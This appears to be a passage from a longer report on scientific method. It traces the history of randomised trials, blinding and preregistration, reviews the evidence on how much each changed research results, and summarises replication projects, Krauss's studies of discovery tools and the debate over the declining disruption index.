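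Improvements to a method can also shrink when a very different method would be much better, because people who work by small steps can reach a point where every small change makes things worse. A walker in fog who always goes uphill will find the slope levelling off near the top of the nearest hill, even if there is a higher mountain across the valley. The best method may change with the task, too. Galison points out that scientists who build devices a few billionths of a metre across now make images to assemble things, and care more about whether a device works reliably than whether the picture is a faithful copy. They need standards that Albinus and Grashey had no reason to develop. How far present methods are from the best possible ones is a question for formal theories of inference. The size of a single improvement is easier to measure, provided that researchers can compare work done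 with and without the technique, as they can for randomised trials.

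## Randomisation, blinding and preregistration: when they arrived and what they changed

The effect of a research technique is easiest to measure in medicine, because doctors have often tested the same treatment with and without the technique. Researchers have studied three techniques most. Randomisation means assigning subjects to treatments by chance, so that hidden differences do not systematically favour one group. Blinding means keeping subjects, experimenters or analysts from knowing who received what. Preregistration means publicly fixing the hypothesis and the analysis before seeing the data.

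Randomisation, blinding and preregistration became normal only after about 1950, though none of them requires a new instrument. If people overlooked such simple improvements for centuries, they may be overlooking others now.

### How chance assignment removes an illusion

Suppose a doctor gives a useless drug to 100 patients and compares them with 100 who go without it. He tends to choose patients who look strong enough to benefit, so the drug group has 80 mild cases and 20 severe ones, while the untreated group has 20 mild and 80 severe. With or without the drug, 90% of mild cases and 40% of severe ones recover. So 80 patients recover in the drug group (72 mild and 8 severe), and 50 recover in the untreated group (18 mild and 32 severe). The drug seems to raise the recovery rate from 50% to 80%.

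If the doctor had shuffled the 200 names and given the drug to the first 100, each group would have had 50 mild and 50 severe cases on average, and 65% of each would have recovered. A single shuffle is usually a little uneven, and each extra mild case in the drug group shifts the gap between the two recovery rates by one percentage point in the drug's favour. But more than 95% of shuffles put between 43 and 57 mild cases in the drug group, so uneven severity would seldom create a gap of more than 7 points. A split as favourable to the drug as the doctor's own choice would come up about three times in a billion billion shuffles. With 2,000 patients, uneven severity would seldom create a gap of much more than 2 points.

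The doctor could have balanced severity by hand if he had thought of it, but shuffling also roughly balances the things he did not think of or could not measure. Because he knows how a shuffle works, he can also calculate how often luck alone would produce a difference as large as the one he found.

### From Lind's sailors to streptomycin

In 1747 James Lind, a surgeon on HMS Salisbury, took 12 sailors with scurvy whose cases were as similar as he could find. He kept them in the same part of the ship on the same diet and gave each pair a different remedy: cider, dilute sulphuric acid, vinegar, sea water, a spiced paste, or two oranges and a lemon a day. When the fruit ran out after six days, one of the two men eating it was fit for duty, and the other had recovered better than anyone else. Lind chose the pairs himself, so this was a controlled trial without randomisation. He published the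 result in 1753, in a long treatise that also recommended many other things, and the Royal Navy only began to issue lemon juice generally in 1795.

The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce and his student Joseph Jastrow randomised an experiment in 1884, though hardly anyone copied their design. They wanted to know whether some differences in weight are too small for people to feel. An operator made the pressure on the subject's finger slightly heavier or lighter, while a screen hid the apparatus. A shuffled pack of playing cards set the order of the changes, so that the subject could not guess from a pattern. Even when subjects thought they were guessing, they were right about three times in five.

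Ronald Fisher, a statistician at the Rothamsted agricultural station in England, turned randomisation into a general principle. Some parts of a field are more fertile than others, so a new variety of wheat can look better merely because it grew on better soil. In *Statistical Methods for Research Workers* (1925), a 1926 paper and *The Design of Experiments* (1935), Fisher told researchers to assign treatments to plots by chance. He explained the logic with the example of a woman who claimed that she could taste whether the milk or the tea had gone into the cup first. In the test, she tastes eight cups in random order, four of each kind, and tries to pick out the four with milk first. There are 70 ways to pick four cups from eight, so someone who guesses has a 1 in 70 chance of getting them all right.

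William Gosset, a statistician at the Guinness brewery, objected to random assignment because chance sometimes puts one variety on most of the good soil. He preferred to alternate the varieties in strips, which evens out a gradual change in fertility. Fisher answered that nobody could validly calculate the size of the remaining error without random assignment. Researchers today often balance the differences they know about and randomise the rest.

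Doctors had meanwhile been assigning patients to treatments alternately. In 1898 the Danish physician Johannes Fibiger published a trial in which he gave diphtheria serum only to patients who arrived on alternate days. Of 239 patients who received it, 8 died, compared with 30 of 245 who did not. The weakness of this design is that a doctor knows which treatment the next patient will get, so he can move a very sick patient into the other group by delaying admission for a day.

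The British Medical Research Council closed that loophole in its trial of streptomycin for tuberculosis of the lungs, published in 1948. The statistician Austin Bradford Hill used random numbers to decide each patient's treatment and put the decisions in sealed envelopes, which staff opened only after accepting the patient. Of 107 patients, 55 received streptomycin and bed rest, and 52 received bed rest alone. After six months, 4 of the 55 (7%) and 14 of the 52 (27%) had died. Experts who did not know each patient's group saw considerable improvement in the X-rays of 28 patients on the drug and 4 of the controls. Many patients developed resistant bacteria, and after a year 12 patients on the drug and 24 controls had died.

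*How nobel-prize breakthroughs in economics emerge and the field's influential empirical methods* (Krauss, 2024) dates randomised controlled trials to that year and notes that economists adopted them only after other fields, such as public health. In medicine, these trials became normal during the 1960s, after a 1962 law required American drug companies to prove with well-controlled studies that a new drug works.

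### What randomisation changed

In 1966 Norman Grace, Hugo Muench and Thomas Chalmers collected 51 studies of the portacaval shunt, an operation that reroutes blood around a diseased liver to prevent bleeding. Of the 32 studies with no control group, 24 reported marked enthusiasm for the operation, as did 10 of the 15 with non-randomised controls. None of the four randomised trials did. Surgeons had presumably operated on patients who were fit enough to survive surgery, and, as with the mild and severe cases, those patients would have tended to do better than the others even if the treatment did nothing. Four trials are not many, but if the operation did little good, this selection probably explains much of the enthusiasm in the uncontrolled studies.

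Randomised trials have also overturned treatments based on plausible theory. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack predict sudden death, so in the 1980s many doctors prescribed drugs that suppress them. In a randomised trial published in 1991, 63 of 755 patients on such drugs died within about ten months, compared with 26 of 743 on a placebo. Doctors could not have noticed this in their own practice, because they expected some of these patients to die anyway.

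Hormone therapy after the menopause is a more disputed case. Women who chose to take hormones had much less heart disease than women who did not, but they also tended to be richer and healthier. In 2002 the Women's Health Initiative, a randomised trial of 16,608 women, found about 29% more heart disease among those who took oestrogen with progestin. The women in the trial were older than typical users, which may explain part of the disagreement.

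These examples compare randomised trials with studies that did not randomise at all. Trials that randomise badly are usually much less misleading. *Compelling evidence from meta-epidemiological studies demonstrates overestimation of effects in randomized trials* (Wang, Parpia and colleagues, 2024) combined 41 studies that compared better and worse trials of the same treatments, and expressed the difference as a ratio of odds ratios. The odds of dying are the number of patients who die divided by the number who survive, and an odds ratio of 0.80 means that a drug cuts those odds by a fifth. If the odds ratio is 0.80 in careful trials and 0.72 in careless ones, the ratio between them is 0.90, and the careless trials exaggerate the drug's benefit. The ratio was 0.94 for trials with a poor method of generating random assignments and 0.92 for trials that failed to conceal the next assignment from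 staff. An error of 6% or 8% can matter for a drug with a small benefit, but it is too small to have made streptomycin look ineffective or the shunt look highly effective.

### Blinding

Randomisation makes the groups alike at the start, but people can still treat them differently afterwards. Patients who know that they are getting the new drug may report feeling better. Their doctors may give them more attention, and whoever judges the outcome may see the improvement they hope for. Worthington made a similar error of judgement when he saw splashes as more regular in shape than his camera showed them to be.

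Blinding is older than randomised trials. In 1784 a French royal commission, whose members included Benjamin Franklin and Antoine Lavoisier, investigated the claim that healers could cure people with an invisible magnetic fluid. The commissioners blindfolded some subjects. They found that people felt the effects when they wrongly believed someone was magnetising them, and felt nothing when someone did it without their knowledge.

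In 1835 critics of homeopathy in Nuremberg went further. They shuffled numbered bottles, filled half with water and half with an extremely dilute salt solution, and kept the list of contents sealed until the volunteers had reported. Of the 50 people who reported, 8 had noticed anything unusual, and 5 of those had drunk the solution. This was a randomised, double-blind trial, 113 years before the streptomycin trial. The investigators in Paris and Nuremberg were testing claims they already doubted, and doctors took much longer to apply the same suspicion to treatments they believed in.

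*Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues, 2020) describes blinding as an established principle since around 1950 and reports that about 60% of trials now use it in some form. Surprisingly, it found that unblinded trials did not, on average, exaggerate the benefits of treatment, whether it was the patients, the staff or the assessors who knew the assignments. The finding is based on 142 analyses, containing 1,153 trials, from reviews by Cochrane, an organisation that pools trials of medical treatments. Each analysis combined blinded and unblinded trials of the same treatment.

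The margins of error were wide, however. For patients reporting their own symptoms, the ratio was 0.91, but anything from 0.61 to 1.34 was plausible, so a lack of blinding could have inflated the benefit considerably or even reduced it. Two later reviews, one by Wang and colleagues and the other *The impact of blinding on trial results* (Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues, 2023), found more exaggeration.

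| Who was not blinded | Moustgaard and colleagues | Pitre and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 0.91 (0.61 to 1.34), patient-reported outcomes | 0.85 (0.76 to 0.96) | 0.36 (0.28 to 0.48), patient-reported outcomes |
| Outcome assessors | 1.01 (0.86 to 1.18), subjective outcomes | 0.82 (0.71 to 0.96) | 0.69 (0.51 to 0.93), subjective outcomes |
| Healthcare providers | 1.01 (0.84 to 1.19), decisions such as readmission | 0.92 (0.79 to 1.07) | uncertain |

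*Ratios of odds ratios, with 95% intervals. Below 1, unblinded trials make the treatment look better.*

The figure of 0.36 is far from the others. It appears to come from a 2014 review by Asbjørn Hróbjartsson, who also worked on the 2020 study, and his colleagues. They found 12 trials that had randomly assigned patients to a blinded or an unblinded part. Comparing those two parts is much fairer than comparing separate trials, which may differ in many ways besides blinding. But ten of the 12 trials tested acupuncture, and patients in the unblinded part knew whether they had received needles at all. A patient's belief probably matters more in such trials than in a trial of blood-pressure pills.

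Pitre and colleagues found 83 trials in which blinded and unblinded assessors judged the same patients. The ratio was 0.86, with an interval of 0.81 to 0.92. This is probably the most trustworthy single number on blinding, and it suggests a moderate bias. Comparisons between trials are weaker evidence, and Pitre and colleagues rated nearly all the studies they reviewed as at high or probably high risk of bias.

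The method of the 2020 study could also have hidden an effect, because it could include a treatment only if some of its trials were blinded and others were not. This left out fields where researchers think blinding essential and always use it. *Re: Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects*, a letter to the BMJ, agreed with the study's conclusion but called its results untenable because the analyses were so highly selected. Moustgaard and colleagues themselves recommended that researchers keep using blinding and that someone repeat the study. Contrary to the usual view of blinding, however, they found no sign that the bias grew as outcomes became more subjective.

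Blinding may matter more for side effects than for benefits. *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms* compares blinded and unblinded trials of the same drugs. It reports a ratio of 0.68 for trials in which patients knew their treatment, so the drugs looked safer in those trials. That figure comes from only 82 of the more than 10,000 trials collected.

### Preregistration and registered reports

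Lind's trial can illustrate what preregistration adds. Suppose he had drawn lots to assign two men to each of the six remedies, and none of the remedies did anything. There are 66 possible pairs among 12 men, so the two who recovered best would be the fruit-eaters one time in 66. But they would share a remedy, whichever it was, one time in 11. The result would therefore have been fairly strong evidence for fruit if Lind had named it beforehand, but much weaker if he had waited to see which pair did best and then written about that remedy. His readers could not have known which he had done.

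Modern trials offer far more choice of outcomes. A researcher who measures ten unrelated outcomes, and applies the usual 5% threshold to each, has a 40% chance of finding at least one apparent benefit from a useless drug. She need not be dishonest to report it, because it is easy to decide afterwards that blood pressure, say, was the important outcome all along.

A 1997 US law created ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry where researchers declare in advance which outcomes they will measure. From 2005, the leading medical journals refused to publish unregistered trials. Psychologists became interested in preregistration a few years later, partly because Daryl Bem used the normal methods of his field in nine experiments that seemed to show psychic abilities, and published them in one of its best journals in 2011.

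*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) is the best-known comparison of trials with and without preregistration. It covers 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, none of which were registered in advance, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on their main outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 onwards, all of which were registered in advance, 2 (8%) did.

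Kaplan and Irvin also found that in 12 of the 25 registered trials, some heart-related measure other than the declared one showed a significant benefit. Without registration, some of those teams might have reported that measure as their main result, and the success rate could have stayed near its old level. This is the most persuasive evidence in the paper because it compares two ways of reporting the same trials.

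The drop from 57% to 8% is harder to interpret. Kaplan and Irvin split the trials at the point when registration began, so anything else that changed around 2000 could also explain the drop, and they don't claim to have proved that registration caused it. They could rule out a few other explanations. For instance, about the same share of trials used a placebo in both periods (60% and 64%), so the later drugs were not tested against tougher competitors. But ordinary care for heart patients had improved, which left less for a new drug to add. Several of the earlier successes were real, such as treating high blood pressure and giving beta-blockers after a heart attack, and doctors were using those treatments by 2000. Deaths from all causes leave researchers less room to choose a convenient outcome. Five of the earlier trials showed fewer deaths and at most one of the later ones did, a difference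 small enough to be luck.

A journal can still reject a registered study because its result is dull. Under a registered report, reviewers assess the plan and the journal decides whether to publish before anyone knows the results. The parapsychologist Martin Johnson introduced a similar format at the *European Journal of Parapsychology* in 1976, and it ran for seventeen years. Mainstream psychology journals began offering registered reports in 2013.

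Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 standard papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the standard papers and 44% of the registered reports. Many of the registered reports repeated earlier studies, and the researchers repeating them may have doubted the findings from the start, but even among the reports on new questions, only about half had positive results.

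The 96% would be suspicious even with nothing to compare it to. If every hypothesis psychologists tested were true, studies with an 80% chance of detecting a true effect would produce positive results only 80% of the time. To reach 96% honestly, psychologists would have to be right nearly always and run much larger studies than they usually do. Many negative results must therefore have gone unpublished or been turned into positive ones. Scheel and colleagues think registered reports reduce both problems, though they could not measure the two effects separately. Ordinary preregistration, which comes with no promise of publication, seems to make less difference. In 2019 Thomas Schäfer and Marcus Schwarz found positive results in 64% of preregistered psychology papers and 79% of others.

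### Could people have done this centuries earlier?

Kelly (2006) points out in *Speculations on the Future of the Scientific Method* that the randomised double-blind experiment and the placebo became part of the scientific method only in the previous 80 years, and he expects the method to change even more in the next 80. If people could have shuffled names, covered someone's eyes and written down predictions centuries earlier, the late adoption of randomisation, blinding and preregistration counts against the claim that scientific methods are near-optimal, because random assignment alone would have exposed many useless and harmful treatments.

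History supports the claim that these methods were possible earlier, and Kelly dates the placebo too late. In 1799 the English physician John Haygarth treated patients with wooden rods painted to look like the metal "tractors" that a fashionable healer sold, and the wooden ones worked just as well. Even earlier, the Flemish physician Jan Baptist van Helmont, who died in 1644, challenged doctors who believed in bloodletting to take several hundred poor patients from hospitals and camps and divide them by lot. He would treat his half without bleeding, his opponents would treat theirs in the usual way, and they would compare the number of funerals. Nobody seems to have accepted the challenge. Something close to preregistration was also possible, because eighteenth-century scientists deposited sealed notes with the Academy of Sciences in Paris to prove later that they had made a discovery first,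 and they could have recorded predictions in the same way.

But the techniques had preconditions, one of them mathematical. A doctor who sees 4 deaths in one group and 14 in the other has to judge whether luck could have produced the difference. The theory of probability dates only from the 1650s, and Gosset worked out how to judge averages from small samples in 1908. In principle, van Helmont's contemporaries could have managed without formulas by marking 18 cards in a pack of 107, dealing the pack repeatedly into piles of 55 and 52, and counting how often the marked cards split so unevenly. They lacked the idea, though, that they could learn anything about a drug by dealing cards.

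Another precondition is a belief that patients are comparable. Physicians who followed the ancient theory of the four humours thought that each patient had a different imbalance and needed a different treatment. They would have seen little point in counting recoveries among 50 people who all received the same remedy, because it would not have suited them all. This attitude was still present in the 1830s, when Pierre Louis counted deaths among 77 pneumonia patients in Paris. Of the patients bled in the first four days, 44% died, compared with 25% of those bled later. Critics replied that averages were useless to a doctor at the bedside.

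Trials also need organisation. Somebody has to gather enough patients with the same disease, persuade their doctors to follow a common plan, and get those doctors to admit that they do not know which treatment is better. In the streptomycin trial, a shortage of the drug helped with the last problem. Britain could afford only a small supply, so most patients would have gone without it anyway, and nobody could complain that the trial had deprived them. Registries needed a law to create them and editors willing to reject papers on unregistered trials.

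These preconditions explain much of the delay in adopting large randomised trials, since Hill's trial came only about twenty years after Fisher's first papers on the subject. The preconditions explain much less of the delay in adopting blinding, which investigators in Nuremberg combined with chance assignment in 1835 but doctors adopted only around 1950. Preregistration needed almost no new knowledge. Its main obstacle was that no individual researcher gained by committing to an analysis plan in advance while her competitors remained free to change theirs.

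The late-arrival argument therefore holds in a narrower form. Several people thought of these techniques and used them, but their professions had little reason to follow. Any similar improvement available today is perhaps more likely to be an idea that somebody has already published, and that researchers have no incentive to adopt, than one that nobody has imagined. Kelly's 2006 essay listed compiling negative results as a future technique, and trial registries have since made that partly possible. The argument is still biased, because it considers only ideas that turned out well. Physicians also ignored many bad proposals, which nobody counts as missed opportunities.

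### What the replication projects found

If the usual methods let through many false results, many of those results should fail to reappear when someone repeats the studies. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, a group of some 270 researchers, published repeats of 100 experiments from three psychology journals. Of the original studies, 97% had reported a significant effect, but only 36% of the repeats found one. On average, the effects in the repeats were about half as large as in the originals. The project made replication a public issue, though it covered only one field and one year of papers.

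In 2025 the Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative reported that teams across Brazil had repeated 47 laboratory biology experiments that used a few common methods. Between 15% and 45% of the replications succeeded, depending on the definition of success.

*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner et al., 2026), published in *Nature* in April 2026, reports the largest replication test so far in the social sciences. It covered 274 claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018, in fields from economics to education. The replications were large enough that a typical one had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect of the original size. They found a significant result in the same direction for 55% of the claims, or 49% when each paper is given equal weight. The typical correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. If these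 were correlations between sleep and exam marks, sleep would account for about 1% of the differences in marks between students, rather than 6%.

A repeat can fail even when the original effect is real, because the effect may be too small to detect or may depend on something that changed. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 definitions of a successful repeat and got success rates from 29% to 75%. *Evaluation of replication success* (López-Nicolás, 2026) tested those definitions on simulated data and concluded that one original study and one repeat often contain too little information to show whether the original result holds. When the reanalysis pooled each original with its repeat and corrected for likely bias, it found evidence of some effect in 59% to 81% of pairs. Much of the problem may therefore be exaggeration of real effects, which misleads people less than reports of effects that don't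 exist.

*Is a 55% Replication Rate Too Low, Too High, or Just Right?* argues that nobody can call a replication rate low without first saying what it should be. The objection has some merit, because researchers who test only obvious hypotheses could have nearly every result confirmed and learn very little. But it does not excuse the exaggerated effects, because a field can reasonably take risks and still measure its findings accurately.

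The two projects chose their studies differently, so the rise in the replication rate from 36% in 2015 to about half in 2026 is weak evidence that reforms worked. Within the newer sample, later papers did not replicate at a significantly different rate from earlier ones. Most papers in that sample were also published before preregistration became common in their fields, so they provide little evidence about its effect.

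In September 2024 *Nature Human Behaviour* retracted a paper that had claimed to show that reforms work. John Protzko and colleagues, several of them leaders of the reform movement, had published it in November 2023. It covered 16 new findings from four laboratories, which had used large samples, preregistration and open materials, and then repeated one another's experiments. The repeats succeeded 86% of the time, and Protzko's team credited these practices. Joseph Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer objected that there was no comparison group of laboratories working in the old way. They also found that the team had not preregistered the central analysis, although the paper said that they had. The project had originally set out to study why effects shrink when experiments are repeated. In its retraction, the journal cited these misstatements and the choice of outcomes and analyses by people who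 already knew the data.

The retraction removes what had looked like the most direct evidence for the reforms, though it does not show that they fail or that the 16 findings were false. It also shows that even researchers who promote preregistration can change their main question after seeing the results, and that outsiders can discover the change when there is a dated plan to check.

Reform has also left some basic errors uncorrected. The Institute for Replication, which organises checks on published research, asked independent teams to rerun the analyses in 64 articles from 2024 and 2025 in *Psychological Science*, a leading journal. This is an easier test than replication because it uses the original data. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) reports that teams could fully reproduce 58% of the articles from the final dataset,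 but only 28% from the raw data. Most of the problems came from steps that researchers often leave undocumented, such as cleaning the data and excluding participants.

### Fewer false findings and faster discovery

A technique can prevent false conclusions without producing more true ones. The later trials in Kaplan and Irvin were probably reported more honestly than the earlier ones, but only two of the 25 showed a benefit.

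False results slow research down when other people build on them. The imaginary field from the beginning of the report announced 80 true discoveries and 45 false ones. If somebody spends a year following up each of the 125, more than a third of that effort is wasted. If every false discovery could be removed without using any time or money, researchers could follow up the true ones about 1.6 times as fast. If half of all published findings were false, removing them would make this work twice as fast. These are upper limits for the follow-up stage, and actual reforms would achieve less because they take time and money. For instance, a researcher who wants a registered report has to wait for reviewers before she can begin.

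Some of the greatest advances in medicine were obvious without these techniques. Children with severe diabetes, for example, almost always died until doctors began injecting insulin in 1922. Randomisation is most useful for treatments that save, say, one patient in fifty, an effect too small for a doctor to notice unaided. As researchers find the dramatic cures, more of the treatments left to discover probably have small effects like this.

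A negative result can also greatly benefit patients, though a count of new treatments would not include that benefit. Kaplan and Irvin cite an economic analysis of the Women's Health Initiative that estimated a return of about $140 for every dollar spent on the trial, because so many women stopped taking the hormones.

Krauss makes a bolder claim, that new methods are the main cause of breakthroughs. He examined every Nobel-winning discovery in economics, and argues that randomised trials were essential to the rise of experimental economics and that inventing more methods could greatly speed up the field. If he is right, randomisation not only filtered out mistakes but also let economists answer questions they previously could not. But he started from the successes, and a fair test would also count the new methods that produced no breakthroughs.

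## Counts of discoveries and measures of the pace of science

Krauss has extended his claim about economics to the whole of science, using lists of great discoveries. Other researchers have tried to measure whether science is slowing down. Both kinds of work cover far more research than any clinical trial could, but nobody randomly assigned scientists to better or worse methods, so causes are much harder to identify.

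### What 761 great discoveries have in common

Krauss (2024), in *Redefining the scientific method*, examined 761 major discoveries, including 533 that won Nobel Prizes between 1901 and 2022 and 228 others from seven books that each list 100 great scientists and their discoveries. He used each discovery's main publication to record whether the scientists had made observations, run an experiment, tested a hypothesis, and used a sophisticated method or instrument.

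Scientists had observed, experimented and tested a hypothesis in 71% of the great discoveries, so the schoolbook sequence does not describe the other 29%. Roger Penrose's 1965 proof about black holes, for example, involved no direct observation. But every Nobel-winning discovery involved a sophisticated method or instrument, and Krauss calls these tools "a necessary condition for discovery in contemporary science".

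This evidence is weaker than it sounds. His definition of a sophisticated method includes mathematics and statistics as well as lasers and centrifuges, so even John Nash's work on game theory qualifies, and it is hard to think of a modern discovery that would not. Unsuccessful research also uses these tools. If 99% of all modern studies used a sophisticated tool, and having one made no difference to the chance of a breakthrough, we would still expect about 528 of the 533 Nobel-winning discoveries to involve one. Tools may well be necessary for discovery, but that does not explain why some studies that use them lead to breakthroughs and others do not.

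According to the publisher's description of *The Engine of Scientific Discovery* (Krauss, 2026) on the website of the bookseller Readings, each of the great discoveries came after the development of a new tool, and most discoveries now follow within a few years of the tool they needed. *New scientific fields are triggered by powerful new methods* (Krauss, 2025) similarly traced more than 350 fields to new tools.

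A discovery made soon after a tool appears is better evidence that the tool mattered than a discovery that merely used it. Galileo found moons around Jupiter within months of building a good telescope, and nobody could have found them without one. But new tools appear constantly, so much ordinary research also uses tools only a few years old. Theory also often comes before the tool. Einstein predicted gravitational waves a century before physicists detected them, and physicists built the detectors because of his prediction. Any division of credit between the prediction and the detectors would be arbitrary.

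Krauss compares Nobel-winning discoveries only with one another. A fair test would compare researchers who got a new tool with similar researchers who did not. For instance, astronomers compete for time on large telescopes, so a study could compare those who narrowly won time with those who narrowly missed it.

Krauss's work on where tools come from bears more directly on whether people are overlooking good methods. *Discovery tools* (Krauss, 2026) looked at the ten tools that scientists have used most often in Nobel-winning discoveries. Several cost very little to invent. Ernest Lawrence built his first working particle accelerator for about $25 (less than $500 today), and Ernst Ruska's first electron microscope cost the equivalent of about $2,800. Kary Mullis invented PCR, a way of copying a scrap of DNA millions of times, with a test tube, simple reagents and a heat source. Half of the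 inventors were under 35 and not yet professors. Most began with an irritating limit in a tool they already used.

If money was not the main obstacle to these inventions, there may be other cheap tools that no one has invented yet. But ten cases are very few, and all are successes. These tools also differ from blinding, which people could have adopted centuries earlier. Mullis, for example, needed an enzyme that copies DNA, and biochemists had spent decades learning about such enzymes before he used one.

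### Three million papers

Krauss, Rosenfeld and Bornmann (2026), in *The Rising Dominance of Methods Across Science*, asked whether ordinary research has also turned towards methods. They analysed 3.1 million papers from 1980 to 2019 in the natural sciences, medicine, engineering and agriculture. Because there were too many papers to read, they trained a classifier, a program that learns to sort texts from labelled examples.

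Krauss and colleagues chose ten pairs of journals, each with a methods journal and a general journal on a similar subject, such as the *Journal of Neuroscience Methods* and the *Journal of Neuroscience*. They labelled 180,454 papers by the journal each appeared in, and a program learned from the titles and abstracts which words were typical of the methods journals. The program gave a word more weight if a paper used it often and few other papers used it at all. It then estimated the probability that any other paper was a methods paper, and Krauss and colleagues counted the paper as one if the probability was above 50%.

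By this measure, the share of papers that mainly contribute a method rose from about 20% in 1980 to 40% in 2019. It rose among both highly cited and rarely cited papers. Among the most cited 1%, it grew by 0.11 percentage points a year before 1988 and by 3.42 points a year from 1988 to 1991. Krauss and colleagues attribute the growth to cheap computers, larger datasets and more exchange between disciplines.

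The classifier correctly labelled 94% of the papers from the paired journals, but this mostly measures how well it identifies the journal. Each paper's label came from its journal, so a paper in the *Journal of Neuroscience* that mainly introduced a new technique was mislabelled. Scientific language has also changed. A 2015 paper about a gene found with software may read more like a methods paper than a 1980 paper about a gene found by hand. Some of the methods journals are also younger than their partners (*Methods in Ecology and Evolution* dates from 2010, *Global Change Biology* from 1995), so the classifier may be relying partly on recent vocabulary.

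The sudden jump around 1990 needs a further check, because the main data came from Web of Science, a commercial database that has authors' abstracts for most papers only from about 1991. *The decline of disruptive science and technology* (Park, Leahey and Funk, 2021) used the same database and analysed titles from 1945 but abstracts only from 1992. A classifier given only a title has far fewer words to recognise. Krauss and colleagues say they excluded fewer than 3% of papers for missing titles, abstracts or dates, so they may have had the earlier abstracts. Their second database cannot be used to check the jump, because its coverage is good only from the mid-1990s.

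The slower rise after that date is harder to explain away, but it shows how much effort scientists put into tools, not how much the tools helped. Several measures suggest that discovery is slowing down, whereas one would expect it to speed up if new tools are its main cause and the share of papers on them has doubled.

### More researchers for the same progress

The best-known evidence comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Bloom, Jones and colleagues. The paper defines research productivity as the growth rate of some useful quantity divided by the number of researchers working on it. Its main example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. Chip makers kept up this pace for decades, but they eventually needed more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

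The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), citing an earlier version of the paper by Bloom and colleagues, reported that productivity in semiconductors fell by about 6.8% a year, or by half roughly every ten years. Bloom and colleagues found the same pattern across a range of industries, products and firms. According to Nintil, a follow-up study applied their approach outside the United States and also found that progress was getting more expensive.

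These figures depend on treating steady percentage growth as the normal result of steady effort. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects that this is an odd baseline. After 25 doublings, a chip is about 33 million times as dense as at the start, so the next doubling adds 33 million times as much density as the first one did. There are 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so each one now adds almost two million times as much density as a researcher did then.

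Both ways of counting are reasonable. Percentage growth suits an economist who wants to know how much research it takes to keep living standards rising at the same rate. It does not show that researchers have become worse at research, and there is no natural unit for the amount of insight in a doubling. Bloom and colleagues also studied technology rather than knowledge in general, so their results would not reflect a discovery about the age of the universe, for example.

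### How the disruption index works

Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk tried to measure scientific knowledge more directly, by looking at which papers scientists cite. Their CD index (for consolidation and disruption) distinguishes work that builds on earlier research from work that makes it obsolete. They assume that when a paper makes older work obsolete, later scientists will cite the new paper and stop citing the work it was based on.

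Numbers from *How Hard Is It to Impact the Impact of Your Paper?* (2026) illustrate how the index works. Suppose a paper on malaria cites two older papers. Over the next five years, three papers cite only the malaria paper, two cite it together with one of the older papers, and one cites an older paper but not the malaria paper. The index is the first number minus the second, divided by the total of six papers, which gives (3 − 2)/6, or about 0.17. It ranges from −1, when everyone who cites a paper also cites its sources, to 1, when nobody cites those sources any more.

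James Watson and Francis Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.62, because it replaced rival models. A 1965 paper by Walter Kohn and Lu Jeu Sham, which used existing theorems to calculate how electrons behave in matter, scores −0.22. Both papers contributed to Nobel Prizes, so a low score does not mean a paper is unimportant.

Park and colleagues applied the index to 25 million papers and 3.5 million patents. Between 1945 and 2010, the average for papers fell from 0.52 to 0.04 in the social sciences and from 0.36 to 0 in the physical sciences. The wording of titles also became less varied, and verbs such as "produce" and "determine" gave way to verbs such as "improve" and "enhance". The study appeared in *Nature* in 2023 and received worldwide attention, and American politicians cited it.

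However, the number of highly disruptive papers per year hardly changed. If a field continues to publish 100 such papers a year while its total output grows from 1,000 papers to 10,000, their share drops from 10% to 1%. As with Moore's law, the decline is in breakthroughs per unit of effort.

### The quarrel over missing references

In *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024) argued that most of this decline came from errors in the databases. For example, if a database lost the malaria paper's two references, it could not count any paper as citing the malaria paper's sources. All five papers that cite the malaria paper would seem to cite it without its sources, and its score would rise from 0.17 to 5/5, the maximum.

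Holst and colleagues found 972,161 papers with a score of exactly 1 in the original Web of Science data. A bug in the plotting software had left these papers out of Park and colleagues' charts, though the averages included them. In a free database called SciSciNet, 97% of the papers with this score had no recorded references. Holst and colleagues checked 100 of these by hand and found that 93 did cite earlier work, as did 98 out of 100 patents.

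Such errors can make disruption appear to decline if they become rarer over time. If 10% of the papers from 1950 have a false score of 1 and the rest average zero, the overall average is 0.10. If better record-keeping reduces the false scores to 2% by 2010, the average drops to 0.02, an 80% fall without any change in science. When Holst and colleagues removed the papers that scored 1, the decline almost vanished for papers and shrank substantially for patents. But removing every paper with the top score would also hide some of a real decline, since the most disruptive papers are among them.

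Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) replied in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* that the bad data were mostly in their critics' dataset. SciSciNet had about three times as many works without references as their own sources did. At least a fifth of the works they could match to other databases were items such as editorials, obituaries and books rather than research, including the children's book *The Cat in the Hat Comes Back*. Web of Science contained 48 of the 100 papers that Holst and colleagues had checked by hand, and it had recorded the references correctly for 45 of those 48.

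Park and colleagues repeated the analysis with their critics' corrections. When they excluded works without references from SciSciNet, the average paper still fell by about 16 percentile points between 1945 and 2010. In Web of Science, they used Holst and colleagues' statistical model for correcting for missing references, and the index still fell by 0.082. They compare this decline with the difference between an average paper (0.040) and a Nobel-winning one (0.131).

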